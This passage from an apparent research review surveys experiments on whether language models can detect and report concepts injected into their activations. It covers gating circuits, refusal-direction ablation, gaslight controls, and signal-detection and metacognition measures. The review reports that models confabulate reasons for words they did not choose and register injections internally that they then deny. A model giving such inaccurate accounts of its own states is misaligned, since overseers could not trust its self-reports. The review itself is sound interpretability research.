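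Random vectors worked much worse than concept vectors. They had to be considerably longer to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100. The model may be more sensitive to changes along directions it uses for concepts. But concept vectors with their signs reversed, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the originals at the right strength.

### A word the model didn't choose

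In another of Lindsey's tests, which doesn't mention injections, the model reads a sentence and has to give the word that comes to mind, but the experimenter fills in the answer for it, for example "bread" after an unrelated sentence. When the experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that, it usually replies that it was an accident. It could infer this from the text alone, because "bread" is an odd response to the sentence.

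To test whether Opus 4.1 also relies on its earlier activations, Lindsey injected the bread vector while the model processed the sentence, before the forced answer. The model then disowned the word less often than when he injected nothing or an unrelated concept, and in some trials it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the vector after the forced answer had no similar effect.

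In this test, the injection makes the model's report less accurate. The model reports choosing a word that the experimenter actually chose, because the injection altered the internal record the report apparently depends on. So a self-report can depend on internal information and still be false.

A more modest interpretation of the result is that the injection made "bread" seem to fit the sentence, rather than planting an intention to say it. Lindsey measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, to check that the injection hadn't overwritten the text. But the model could copy the sentence correctly and still treat "bread" as relevant to it.

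The injection worked best slightly past the middle of the model, and injecting at the layer that was best for reporting injected thoughts had no effect in this test. Lindsey concludes that the two tests probably rely on different mechanisms, so success on one is weak evidence of a general ability to introspect.

### How a disturbance could switch off "No"

Once a model has said yes, it isn't surprising that it names the concept, because the injection makes words about that concept more probable. It is harder to explain why the model says yes. Lindsey suggests an anomaly-detection mechanism that becomes active when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. A single layer could detect departures from a fixed baseline by assigning one unit to each direction, but normal activations depend on the prompt, so the mechanism would have to adjust its baseline to each prompt.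 It must also have developed for some other purpose, since nobody injects concepts into a model during training.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for such a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public. Lindsey is a coauthor, so this isn't a fully independent check. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model reported an injection in 38% of trials, whether or not it named the right concept, and never reported one when nothing had been injected.

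The average combines very different results for different concepts. The model reported "garlic" every time but never reported "silk" or "irony", although in one "irony" trial it said it felt like a character in a philosophical joke.

The researchers used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but describe what a layer computes rather than what its activations contain. They picked the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "No" and called them gates. The most important gate is highly active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger. Adding the concept vector affects this gate in much the same way as subtracting it.

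When the researchers reset the gates to their normal levels during an injection, the model's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' levels from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore account for much of the effect, but not all of it.

Other features, which the paper calls evidence carriers, reduce the activity of the gates. They are most common in the layers just after the injection, and they become more active as the injection's strength increases. Some are specific to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to things like interjections. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of them makes much difference to the model's answer. When the researchers undid the changes in all the carriers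 that act on the main gate, the gate's activity roughly doubled.

In this account, the model answers "No" by default, and a disturbance removes that default, much as familiar names switch off the refusal in the circuit that Anthropic found.

A simpler explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours "yes". If detection depended on a single direction, reversing a vector that triggers it should prevent it. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. Both versions triggered detection for 23.3% of the pairs. Those cases fit the anomaly hypothesis, because detection depended on how far the activations moved rather than which way. For the other pairs, at most one direction triggered detection, and a single direction explained about 31% of the variation in detection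 rates between concepts, so both explanations are probably partly right.

### Preference training and refusals

Before any chat training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. To find which training stage changes this, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released a copy from each stage. After training on example answers, OLMo's false-alarm rate was still 11.5 percentage points higher than its hit rate. The next stage was preference training, which shows a model two responses to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. After that stage, the hit rate was 9.8 points higher than the false-alarm rate.

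The researchers then did their own preference training with 5,000 pairs of responses and got a difference of 14.4 points. When they randomly swapped which response counted as better, the difference fell to 0.6. Training on the better responses alone didn't work either. The subject of the examples mattered less, since even pairs about maths produced a difference of 7.8 points. The model evidently didn't need examples of introspection, but it isn't clear why comparing responses should help. Something else must also contribute, because the same method achieved at most 4.6 points on Gemma before chat training, compared with 38.2 for Google's own chat version.

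Chat training also seems to suppress reports. It teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and many also learn to deny having thoughts or inner states. Earlier research found that refusals depend largely on one direction in the activations, which researchers can estimate by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Macar and colleagues removed this direction from the activations throughout Gemma. The table gives the results at an injection strength of 2, half the strength in the main experiments.

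| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports a thought after an injection | Reports a thought without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Chat version | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat version, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Macar and colleagues conclude that the chat model can detect far more injections than it reports. Signal detection theory supports this. With the refusal direction removed, d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes trials with an injection from trials without one, is about 1.8. For the ordinary chat version, d′ depends on the exact false alarm rate, but at a rate of one in a thousand it would be about 1.85. On that assumption, removing the direction lowered the model's threshold for saying yes without improving its evidence. For the version without chat training, d′ is about zero, so changing the threshold wouldn't help.

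The researchers also used examples labelled with the correct answer to train a single vector, which they added to the chat model on every trial. The vector raised detection of 100 new concepts by 75 points without any false alarms. They think it amplified an existing mechanism, since injections still worked best in much the same layers. However, training on labelled injections could also have strengthened the link between the signal and the report.

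### When nobody mentions an injection

In the main prompt, Lindsey tells the model exactly what to look for and how often to expect it. Macar and colleagues also tried leaving out this information and asking only "Notice anything unusual?" Both Gemma and the much larger Qwen3-235B then had fewer hits and more false alarms.

Lindsey found something similar when he asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" The model said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, which gives a d′ of only about 0.6. Two of the 50 answers after an injection suggested that the model had detected the injected concept. In one of them, the concept was "amphitheaters" and the model described architectural spaces layered within its processing.

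In both studies, models did worse when asked an open question than when asked directly about a disturbance. This is a serious limitation for anyone hoping that models will volunteer such information, because open questions are closer to ordinary use. Someone who suspects a disturbance can ask about it directly, but nobody can ask about every kind of anomaly in advance.

Whether Gemma produces false alarms also depends on the prompt. It produced none when Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10, but when the prompt said "Trial 30", it reliably and falsely reported detecting a thought about apples.

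### Detection without identification

"Apple" is also the most common wrong answer in the largest study of the question. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model named the right concept in more than about 14% of replies at any layer. Neither claimed a detection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

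Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete, pleasant and common than the injected concepts. When asked to name a word without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability, so it may be giving the same default answer after an injection.

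Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something has happened but not what, and then guess what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of confabulation in people. It also resembles disputed reports of people sensing a change without seeing it.

The wrong guesses are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the grading instructions counted any guess from "the same semantic neighborhood" as correct. A model that detected only that the concept was some kind of weather would have got credit, so the guesses marked wrong were bound to be mostly unrelated to the concept. The models' low rate of correct answers, even with such lenient grading, is stronger evidence.

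In the paper's other experiments, the researchers tried to change identification without changing detection. In one, they replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the concept word, such as "Bread." At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct identification rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. Its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer, and Qwen never reported an injection when the word appeared without one. In another, they stopped the injection just before the model began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.

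Correct answers also came later than wrong ones. Qwen typically gave the wrong answer "apple" about 12 words into its reply, while correct names appeared after as many as 43 words on average, depending on the layer. One would expect this delay if the model first says yes for some general reason and the continuing injection then gradually pushes its words towards the concept.

Gemma's circuit may explain why the model can detect an injected concept without identifying it. Many evidence carriers, some specific to one subject, act on far fewer gates, so a gate's low activity doesn't show which carriers caused it. Macar and colleagues also tested identification separately by starting Gemma's answer with a claim of detection and letting it complete the name. Resetting the gates had removed most detections, but it reduced correct identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection still depends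 partly on the concept, since garlic is much easier to detect than silk.

### A general push towards "yes"

Lederman and Mahowald, like Lindsey, asked factual questions during injections and found that the answers rarely changed from no to yes. They then tried false claims closer to the original prompt. In one, the researcher tells the model that he can give it the sensation of having hands and will do so half of the time. With an injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel its hands in 29% of trials. It also said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

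For comparison, Qwen reported injected thoughts about 30% to 60% of the time in similar settings. The injection question always got more yes answers than these controls, but the gap was much smaller than with factual questions.

The claims about hands may not be purely a bias. A model might detect that its state is unusual and, having just read that it may receive hands, attribute the unusual state to them. The report would then depend on a real signal but misdescribe it. This explanation doesn't work well for the question about the cow, because that question isn't about the model.

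At many other layers, Qwen and Llama were as likely to report an injection in a different model as in themselves. They had no evidence about the other model, so their reports about themselves at those layers are weak evidence that they detected the injection. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the layers where the two rates differed as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. They withdrew this claim after noticing that the prompt about the other model was longer. A similarly long prompt about the model itself also made it report injections less often.

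Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, reached a more negative result with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept into one sentence and asked whether the model had detected a thought there. They measured how much the injection raised the logit for "YES" relative to "NO", rather than counting answers. With the strongest injection in the first layer, this difference rose by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

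The paper reports a detection accuracy of 97.3% for that strongest injection, but only after subtracting the model's usual preference for "NO". That preference was 3.96 logits, so a rise of 3.19 would on average still leave the model answering "NO".

This result also shows a weakness in controls that only count answers. Suppose an injection adds 3 logits in favour of "yes" to every question. If the initial probability of "yes" is 10%, it will rise to 69%. If it is 0.01%, as it might be for a question about breathing underwater, it will rise to only 0.2%. A researcher who counts answers would see a large effect on the first question and none on the second, although the push was the same. Lindsey's control with unrelated questions therefore can't fully exclude a general push towards "yes".

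Lederman and Mahowald compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" inside Qwen and Llama and found that injections mostly moved answers to factual questions towards "no". A uniform push towards "yes" can't explain this, so the measurements help to rule it out for larger models, though it may well explain the smaller model's results.

### Finding the disturbed sentence

Hahami and colleagues then changed the task so that a tendency to answer "yes" couldn't help. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one it was. They rotated the injection through all ten sentences so that neither wording nor position could reveal the answer. The model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When two sentences received injections, the model picked the one with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50%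 by chance.

A forced choice can reveal information that a yes-or-no question misses, as with the people who denied noticing a red line. But it also keeps the model from answering no, because the experimenters wrote the beginning of its answer, including the claim to have detected a thought.

The model succeeded only when the injection came in the first few layers, and did no better than chance from about layer 11 onwards. After an injection in layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 shifted their attention most strongly towards the disturbed sentence. Later layers then gradually turned this into an answer. Hahami and colleagues think the model uses the same general processes it uses for ordinary text, rather than a special mechanism for introspection.

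That seems plausible, and it makes the result weaker evidence of introspection. An injection in layer 2 changes the activations early in the model's processing, so it may have much the same effect as an odd word in the sentence. If attention goes to whatever stands out, that sentence's number could become more probable without the model representing anything about its own state. But the answer does depend on internal information that isn't in the text, and the model can use it to choose between ten options.

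### Asking after the injection has ended

In most of these experiments, the injection continues while the model answers, so it can influence the wording directly. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a concept while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply, then stopped the injection before asking about it. Language models store intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them when processing later ones. With the injection off, any trace of the concept had to come from these stored results.

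Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes", averaged over nine concepts, rather than collecting written answers. At first, an injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document explaining how a model could draw on its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With these additions, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

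If we treat these probabilities as false-alarm and hit rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to 2.2, so the document must have done more than make the model more likely to say yes. Documents of similar length about gardening or the history of human introspection helped much less with this version of the question.

But the document doesn't help every model. Adding it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, from 75.2% to 37.9%. The smaller Qwen model was most accurate, at 84%, when the researchers vaguely asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added meaningless filler text. They point out that a model could answer that question just because the concept is still active, without recognising that anyone had interfered. The Qwen model also did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained its weights, so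 it probably couldn't tell what kind of intervention they had made.

The controls were mostly reassuring. Injections barely affected questions with a clear answer, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But on questions the model found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by as much as 25.8 points. In several conditions, this increase was larger than the one for the question about injections.

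Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found more information about the injected concept than Lederman and Mahowald's results might suggest. They gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and examined the probability of each number in the model's late layers. In the best condition, these probabilities carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept, enough to narrow nine equally likely concepts to about three. The model almost always identified "programming" correctly but never identified "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that a concept can leave traces in the activations without the model recognising it as an injection.

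### A "yes" that fades before the answer

Both studies found signs of detection in models that answered no. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the activations of an earlier layer, to estimate which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In the smaller Qwen model, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald looked only at trials where their models had denied an injection. In the middle layers, the injection often multiplied the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" by 10 to 1,000, though an appendix gives much larger figures. The effect shrank towards the final layers.

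These models seem to register many injections that they don't report, although the logit lens is only a rough guide. The final scoring step is designed for the last layer, so a high score for "yes" at an earlier layer needn't mean that the model was about to answer yes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage claims of unusual abilities, or that such claims are rare in training text. Gates like Gemma's could produce a similar pattern, but the researchers didn't look for them in their own models. They also didn't test whether a model can distinguish an injection from an odd prompt.

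## How can one test whether a report depends on an internal anomaly signal?

Suppose researchers show 100 odd pictures to two models, and each model mentions the oddity in 20 of them. The researchers also measure an internal anomaly signal for every picture and compare the 50 pictures with the strongest signals to the other 50.

| | Reports in the stronger half | Reports in the weaker half | Total |
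|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Only A's reports track the signal, though the totals are the same. If A's reports were unrelated to the signal, 18 or more of them would fall in the stronger half about once in 20,000 tries. The comparison needs a fair number of reports, because with only five, four or more would fall in the stronger half by chance about 18% of the time.

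Even A's reports may not depend on the signal. A completely black picture may produce a stronger signal than a dim one and also be easier to describe as odd, so signals and reports could rise together even if the reports came from another part of the network. Ruling this out requires further controls, most of which come from a dispute over what would make a self-report count as introspection.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

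*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which rules out reports that the input alone could explain. The second is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as "my normal representation was manipulated" or "I produced this answer by guessing".

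The second condition is needed because everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive computes the label from its hidden states, and nobody thinks it is introspecting. Singh and colleagues compare the difference between using internal states and introspecting on them to the difference between two kinds of computer program. An ordinary program uses the values in memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

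Accurate reports can't establish the second condition. A rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. If injections make vectors longer, the rule will detect them reliably, but it doesn't represent the vector as an activation. A model that really monitored its own states could give the same answers.

Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They also limit their criticism to the strong sense of introspection. Some philosophers think people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on other people, and a model could meet that standard more easily.

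A report about the input doesn't have to meet the second condition. "The image is blank" can depend on an internal anomaly signal through ordinary processing, just as the label a model gives a film review depends on its internal signal for sentiment. Whether reports depend on anomaly signals is therefore a more modest question than whether models introspect, since a model's reports could depend on these signals without the model introspecting.

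### When the input gives the answer away

Some apparent successes at introspection fail the test of privileged access. In *Language models are capable of metacognitive monitoring and control of their internal activations*, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations for short sentences about everyday behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They measured how far each activation vector extended along a chosen direction and used the result to sort the sentences into two groups. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to predict the labels of others. It did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

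But the labels could also be predicted from the sentences themselves. One kind of direction came from a probe trained to detect unethical behaviour, so a model could predict the groups just by judging whether the behaviour was ethical. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, they got a direction with no obvious meaning, and the model's accuracy dropped close to what it would get by always choosing the more common group. For the other kind of direction, which follows the largest variation in the activations, they trained a classifier on the word vectors that enter the first layer. The classifier matched or beat the model, even though these vectors contain no information from the model's later processing.

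They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, such as by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model then has to predict which of three groups its own internal balance between the two answers falls into. Models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers given only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 48% to 57% of the time and did at least as well as the model in every comparison.

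The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from 450 examples and the models from only 30. A match therefore shows that the input contained enough information to solve the task, but not that the models used that information to solve it. The failure with the arbitrary direction is also ambiguous, because a meaningless grouping may be hard to learn from examples even for a model that can monitor its activations. These are fair objections to a claim that models lack access to their activations, but Singh and colleagues claim only that the original results don't establish such access.

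A better positive case is *Self-interpretability* (Plunkett and colleagues, 2025), which Singh and colleagues consider the most carefully controlled study in this literature. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose flats, holidays and other things on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five attributes, and the models saw only examples of choices, never the weights. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights behind their own choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Versions without this training couldn't guess the weights, so common sense can't explain the result. But the models may have learned facts about their preferences during training and recalled them later, rather than monitoring their decisions as they made them.

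### A prompt that imitates an injection

Concept injection meets the first condition by design. But Lindsey's experiment contained only normal and injected trials, so "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true on the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations unaltered but begins the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything is about sushi". The experimenter then explains the injection experiment and asks the model what it detects.

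When the models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms. However, they also reported injections on many gaslight trials. Gemma 3 27B showed this even more clearly, reporting an injection on none of the normal trials, 10.9% of the real injection trials, and 48.5% of the gaslight trials.

These mistakes were partly forced, since the models had no way to report that the prompt itself was strange. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

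| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the gaslight text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model split its answers to real injections almost evenly between the two kinds of interference. It still answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after the gaslight text, but much of that gap arises because it mistook gaslight trials for normal ones. When it reported interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after the gaslight text. With the other version of the instructions, Singh and colleagues found that its performance was close to chance, and none of the other models could reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference either.

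For the trials in the last row of the table, the gaslight text appears in the prompt, so a program that searched for "You are obsessed with" would classify all of them correctly. Llama classified only 27.7% of them correctly. Its mistakes on these trials therefore can't come only from a lack of access to its own states. It may not have understood how the experimenter's three categories applied to the prompt.

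The injections may also have been unusually hard to tell apart from odd text. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer and strength at which each model did best. For Llama 3.1 70B, this was layer 2 of 80, far earlier than in Lindsey's experiment. As with Hahami and colleagues' early injections, an injection this early may affect the model much as an odd word in the prompt would.

### Why the source of a signal isn't decisive

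Singh and colleagues explicitly reject the view that the models in the gaslight experiment failed a test of self-monitoring, because a system can monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. A person, for example, can notice a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it on the radio that morning. A model therefore does not need to tell an injection from an odd prompt in order to monitor itself.

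Telling injections apart from odd prompts is not sufficient either. Injections might leave a characteristic mark that odd prompts do not, such as an unusually long vector in one layer. A simple detector for that mark would then separate the two perfectly without representing anything about the model's own states.

The experiment shows that reports of an injected thought often track irregularity in general rather than injections in particular, which Lindsey's original test couldn't reveal. This is fairly good news for anyone who wants models to mention blank pictures and nonsensical questions, because such reports would need a general sensitivity to irregularity. These models did sometimes report the irregularity, though they misidentified its source.

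Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would make a stronger case for self-monitoring:

- The signal should respond to the full range of cases its supposed meaning covers. A signal for "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
- Later parts of the network should use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge an answer.
- Experimenters should be able to separate it from any simpler cue. If vector length is the suspected cue, they can test long vectors without an injection and injections that leave the length unchanged.

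### Gates, routers and the case for more than a direct mapping

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues disagree with treating anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection, because it can meet all four criteria they adopt from Lindsey. A report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the internal state it describes (grounding), and that influence must not pass through text the model has already written (internality). It must also arise from a representation of the state (what Lindsey calls metacognitive representation) rather than from a direct translation of the state into words.

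Their task resembles Hahami and colleagues' test with ten sentences, but adds a "none" option. The prompt lists ten labeled words, and the researchers either add a concept vector to one word's activations or leave all the words unchanged. The model must give the label of the affected word, or answer "none" if no word was affected. Only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't infer the injection from text it has already written.

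Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B named the right word 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Without an injection, they correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time. Llama's rate of correct "none" answers is poor, and it falls to 13% when the labels are digits in shuffled order.

The researchers then found 32 "gate" attention heads in the middle layers of each model that affect whether the model names a word at all. One or two "router" heads in a later layer affect which word it names. To test the gates, the researchers ran the model with an injection but replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without one. The table shows how often the model then answered "none".

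| Model | Injection | Injection, gates reset | Gates reset, routers from an injected run | No injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 76.3% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 53.9% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 87.8% |

Resetting the gates made the models answer almost as if nothing had been injected. Conversely, when the researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one, Gemma named a word 62.6% of the time, up from 12.2%.

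Another test combined gate outputs from an injection at one word with router outputs from an injection at a different word. The models named the word matching the router outputs in 38% to 40% of trials and the word matching the gate outputs in 3% to 5%.

Zou and colleagues argue that the models do more than map an injection directly to a label, based mainly on the fourth column of the table. If the mapping were direct, giving the routers information about the injection's position should restore the answer, but the models mostly kept answering "none". Something regulates whether the information reaches the answer, which the researchers take as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

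The two-stage circuit counts against the simplest mapping, but it doesn't establish self-monitoring. A burglar alarm with an on-off switch also has one part that registers which window is open and another that controls whether the alarm rings, yet we wouldn't say it monitors itself. Singh and colleagues' second condition concerns what a state represents, and a circuit can fail to meet it whether it has one stage or two. The researchers also selected the gate heads because they could change the answer to or from "none". It would help to know whether the same heads matter when a model answers "none" to a question about the words themselves, such as which of them is an animal.

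Zou and colleagues also argue that the models aren't generic anomaly detectors. When they injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, the models named a word no more often than they did without an injection. This seems to conflict with the gaslight results, though the models may just respond to some kinds of irregularities and not others. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers ranked thousands of concepts by how accurately the models located them and kept the best 300, but didn't select among the random vectors.

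The injections were very strong, at three to six times the length of the activation vector they altered, and came in the first few layers. The researchers also put the concept word itself in the list without injecting anything, to check whether the model was simply treating the affected word as out of place. Models then picked out the replaced word at most 11% of the time, so an odd word in the text didn't have the same effect.

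The size of a disturbance is a poor guide to whether the model will report it. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located badly. The changes that entered the gate heads were only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts, but their match to what the heads respond to was 1.20 to 1.80 times as strong. Researchers who measured only size on each trial could therefore wrongly conclude that reports don't depend on any internal signal.

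### Sham runs and outside observers

The August paper by Ferrara (2026), *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reaches the most negative conclusion in this literature. Ferrara gave eight open-weight models ordinary test questions, altered their activations while they ran, and asked whether their computation had changed. He compared the answers with three controls:

- In sham runs, the model gets the same questions but no alteration, which exposes models that always say yes.
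- In other runs, a random disturbance has the same effect on the model's output probabilities as the real one. A random vector of equal length usually does less damage, so matching on length alone makes the real alteration easier to notice.
- An outside observer sees only the visible text and answers the same questions about the altered model. If the observer does as well as the model, the model's report contains nothing that a reader couldn't have worked out.

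The models' reports distinguished altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs on two models. Ferrara's test put any true advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. Linear probes on the activations, however, detected the alteration with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0% at the altered layer and made no errors on 48 test examples in later layers. A version of Qwen2.5 7B that Ferrara trained to report such alterations detected all 100 new ones and raised no false alarms in 100 sham runs, so the procedure can register correct reports.

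Ferrara's results support the claim that current open-weight models' yes-or-no answers are useless for detecting this kind of event, but not Ferrara's broader conclusion that the models can't introspect on it. The untrained Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, and an observer who always says no gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 however good its evidence is. The confidence the model attached to those answers did differ between altered and sham runs, with an AUROC of 0.647. In signal detection terms, the model had some sensitivity but an extreme criterion.

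The alterations also differed, since Ferrara zeroed, rescaled or replaced activations, or added noise to them, whereas Lindsey added a concept. Zou and colleagues' models didn't report random vectors either, so the two sets of results may be compatible. The models had at most 15 billion parameters, and some of their answers didn't follow the required format and couldn't be used. Counting those answers as "no change" instead of leaving them out would have reversed the sign of the tiny effect.

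The experiments so far have been less strict than the protocol. Ferrara defines the outside observer as the best of three: a fresh copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on visible outputs. The main experiments used only the fresh copy, the weakest of the three. In trials where the question came before the model had written anything, this observer saw only the original prompt. The random disturbance had an impact close to that of the real alteration in only one model. Since no model beat even these weaker controls, the shortcuts don't affect the negative result, but a positive result would have needed the full set of controls.

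### Confidence measured against accuracy

Psychologists have long studied people's reports about their own performance, under the name metacognition. They distinguish how well people do a task from how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Signal detection theory applies to both. For confidence, a hit is high confidence in a right answer and a false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one.

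Doing a task well and judging one's own answers well are hard to separate because better evidence improves both. Suppose an ideal observer decides whether a picture is odd, has no bias towards either answer, and bases its confidence on exactly the evidence behind the decision. If its d′ for the task is 1, its confidence will separate its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.66. If its d′ is 2, the AUROC will be about 0.80. The higher AUROC looks like better self-knowledge, but it comes entirely from better evidence, which the observer uses perfectly in both cases. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) makes this point about language models, where a larger model's confidence may be better informed only because the model gives better answers.

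The usual remedy is a measure called meta-d′, which Maniscalco and Lau introduced in 2012 and Fleming and Lau discussed in *How to Measure Metacognition* (2014). Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as the actual observer's. Because the two values are in the same units, researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′. If the observer with a d′ of 2 had confidence ratings with an AUROC of only 0.66, its meta-d′ would be about 1 and the ratio would be one half, so its confidence would reflect only half of the sensitivity available for the decision.

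*Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies meta-d′ to the confidence ratings that language models write. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that this measure works only for tasks with two options. It uses a simpler alternative, which asks the model "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and counts a "yes" as a hit if the model's actual answer is right. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), "confidence" is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, which isn't a report because researchers read it from the model.

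Meta-d′ is useful here mainly as a guide to comparing models. If a probe separates blank pictures from real ones better in one model than in another, the first model's reports should also be more accurate, even if both models use what they register equally well. A fair comparison should therefore measure how much of each model's own signal is reflected in its reports. Meta-d′ doesn't measure whether a report depends on a particular internal signal, and a high value isn't evidence of second-order computation, since the ideal observer in the example needs only one kind of evidence.

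### Declining a question instead of describing a state

Animals can't rate their confidence in words, so researchers let them decline difficult trials instead. In a typical opt-out test, an animal has to tell two stimuli apart or remember one, and it can skip a trial for a smaller but certain reward. If it skips mostly the trials it would have got wrong, it seems to have some access to its own uncertainty. Hampton (2001) used a test of this kind in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*.

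Sceptics replied that an animal might learn to skip certain stimuli because they had rarely brought a reward, without monitoring its own mind. According to Singh and colleagues, the dispute progressed only when researchers combined behavioural tests with brain recordings.

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) turned the opt-out test into a game for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a difficult question or passes it to a teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. In an earlier phase, the model sees how often the teammate is right. The model never has to describe its confidence, so it can't succeed by repeating what people write about uncertainty.

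Ackerman had tested each model on the same questions beforehand, so he could check whether it kept the ones it was able to answer. A model might also pass a question on because it looks hard, without using any internal signal, so he controlled for each question's topic and length and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many recent models still tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the effect was weak. Across 17 model settings and four sets of questions, the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman could also test whether the uncertainty in those probabilities predicted the decisions, and the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Visible signs of difficulty often predicted the decisions as well as this internal measure did. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet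 raised its team's score above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

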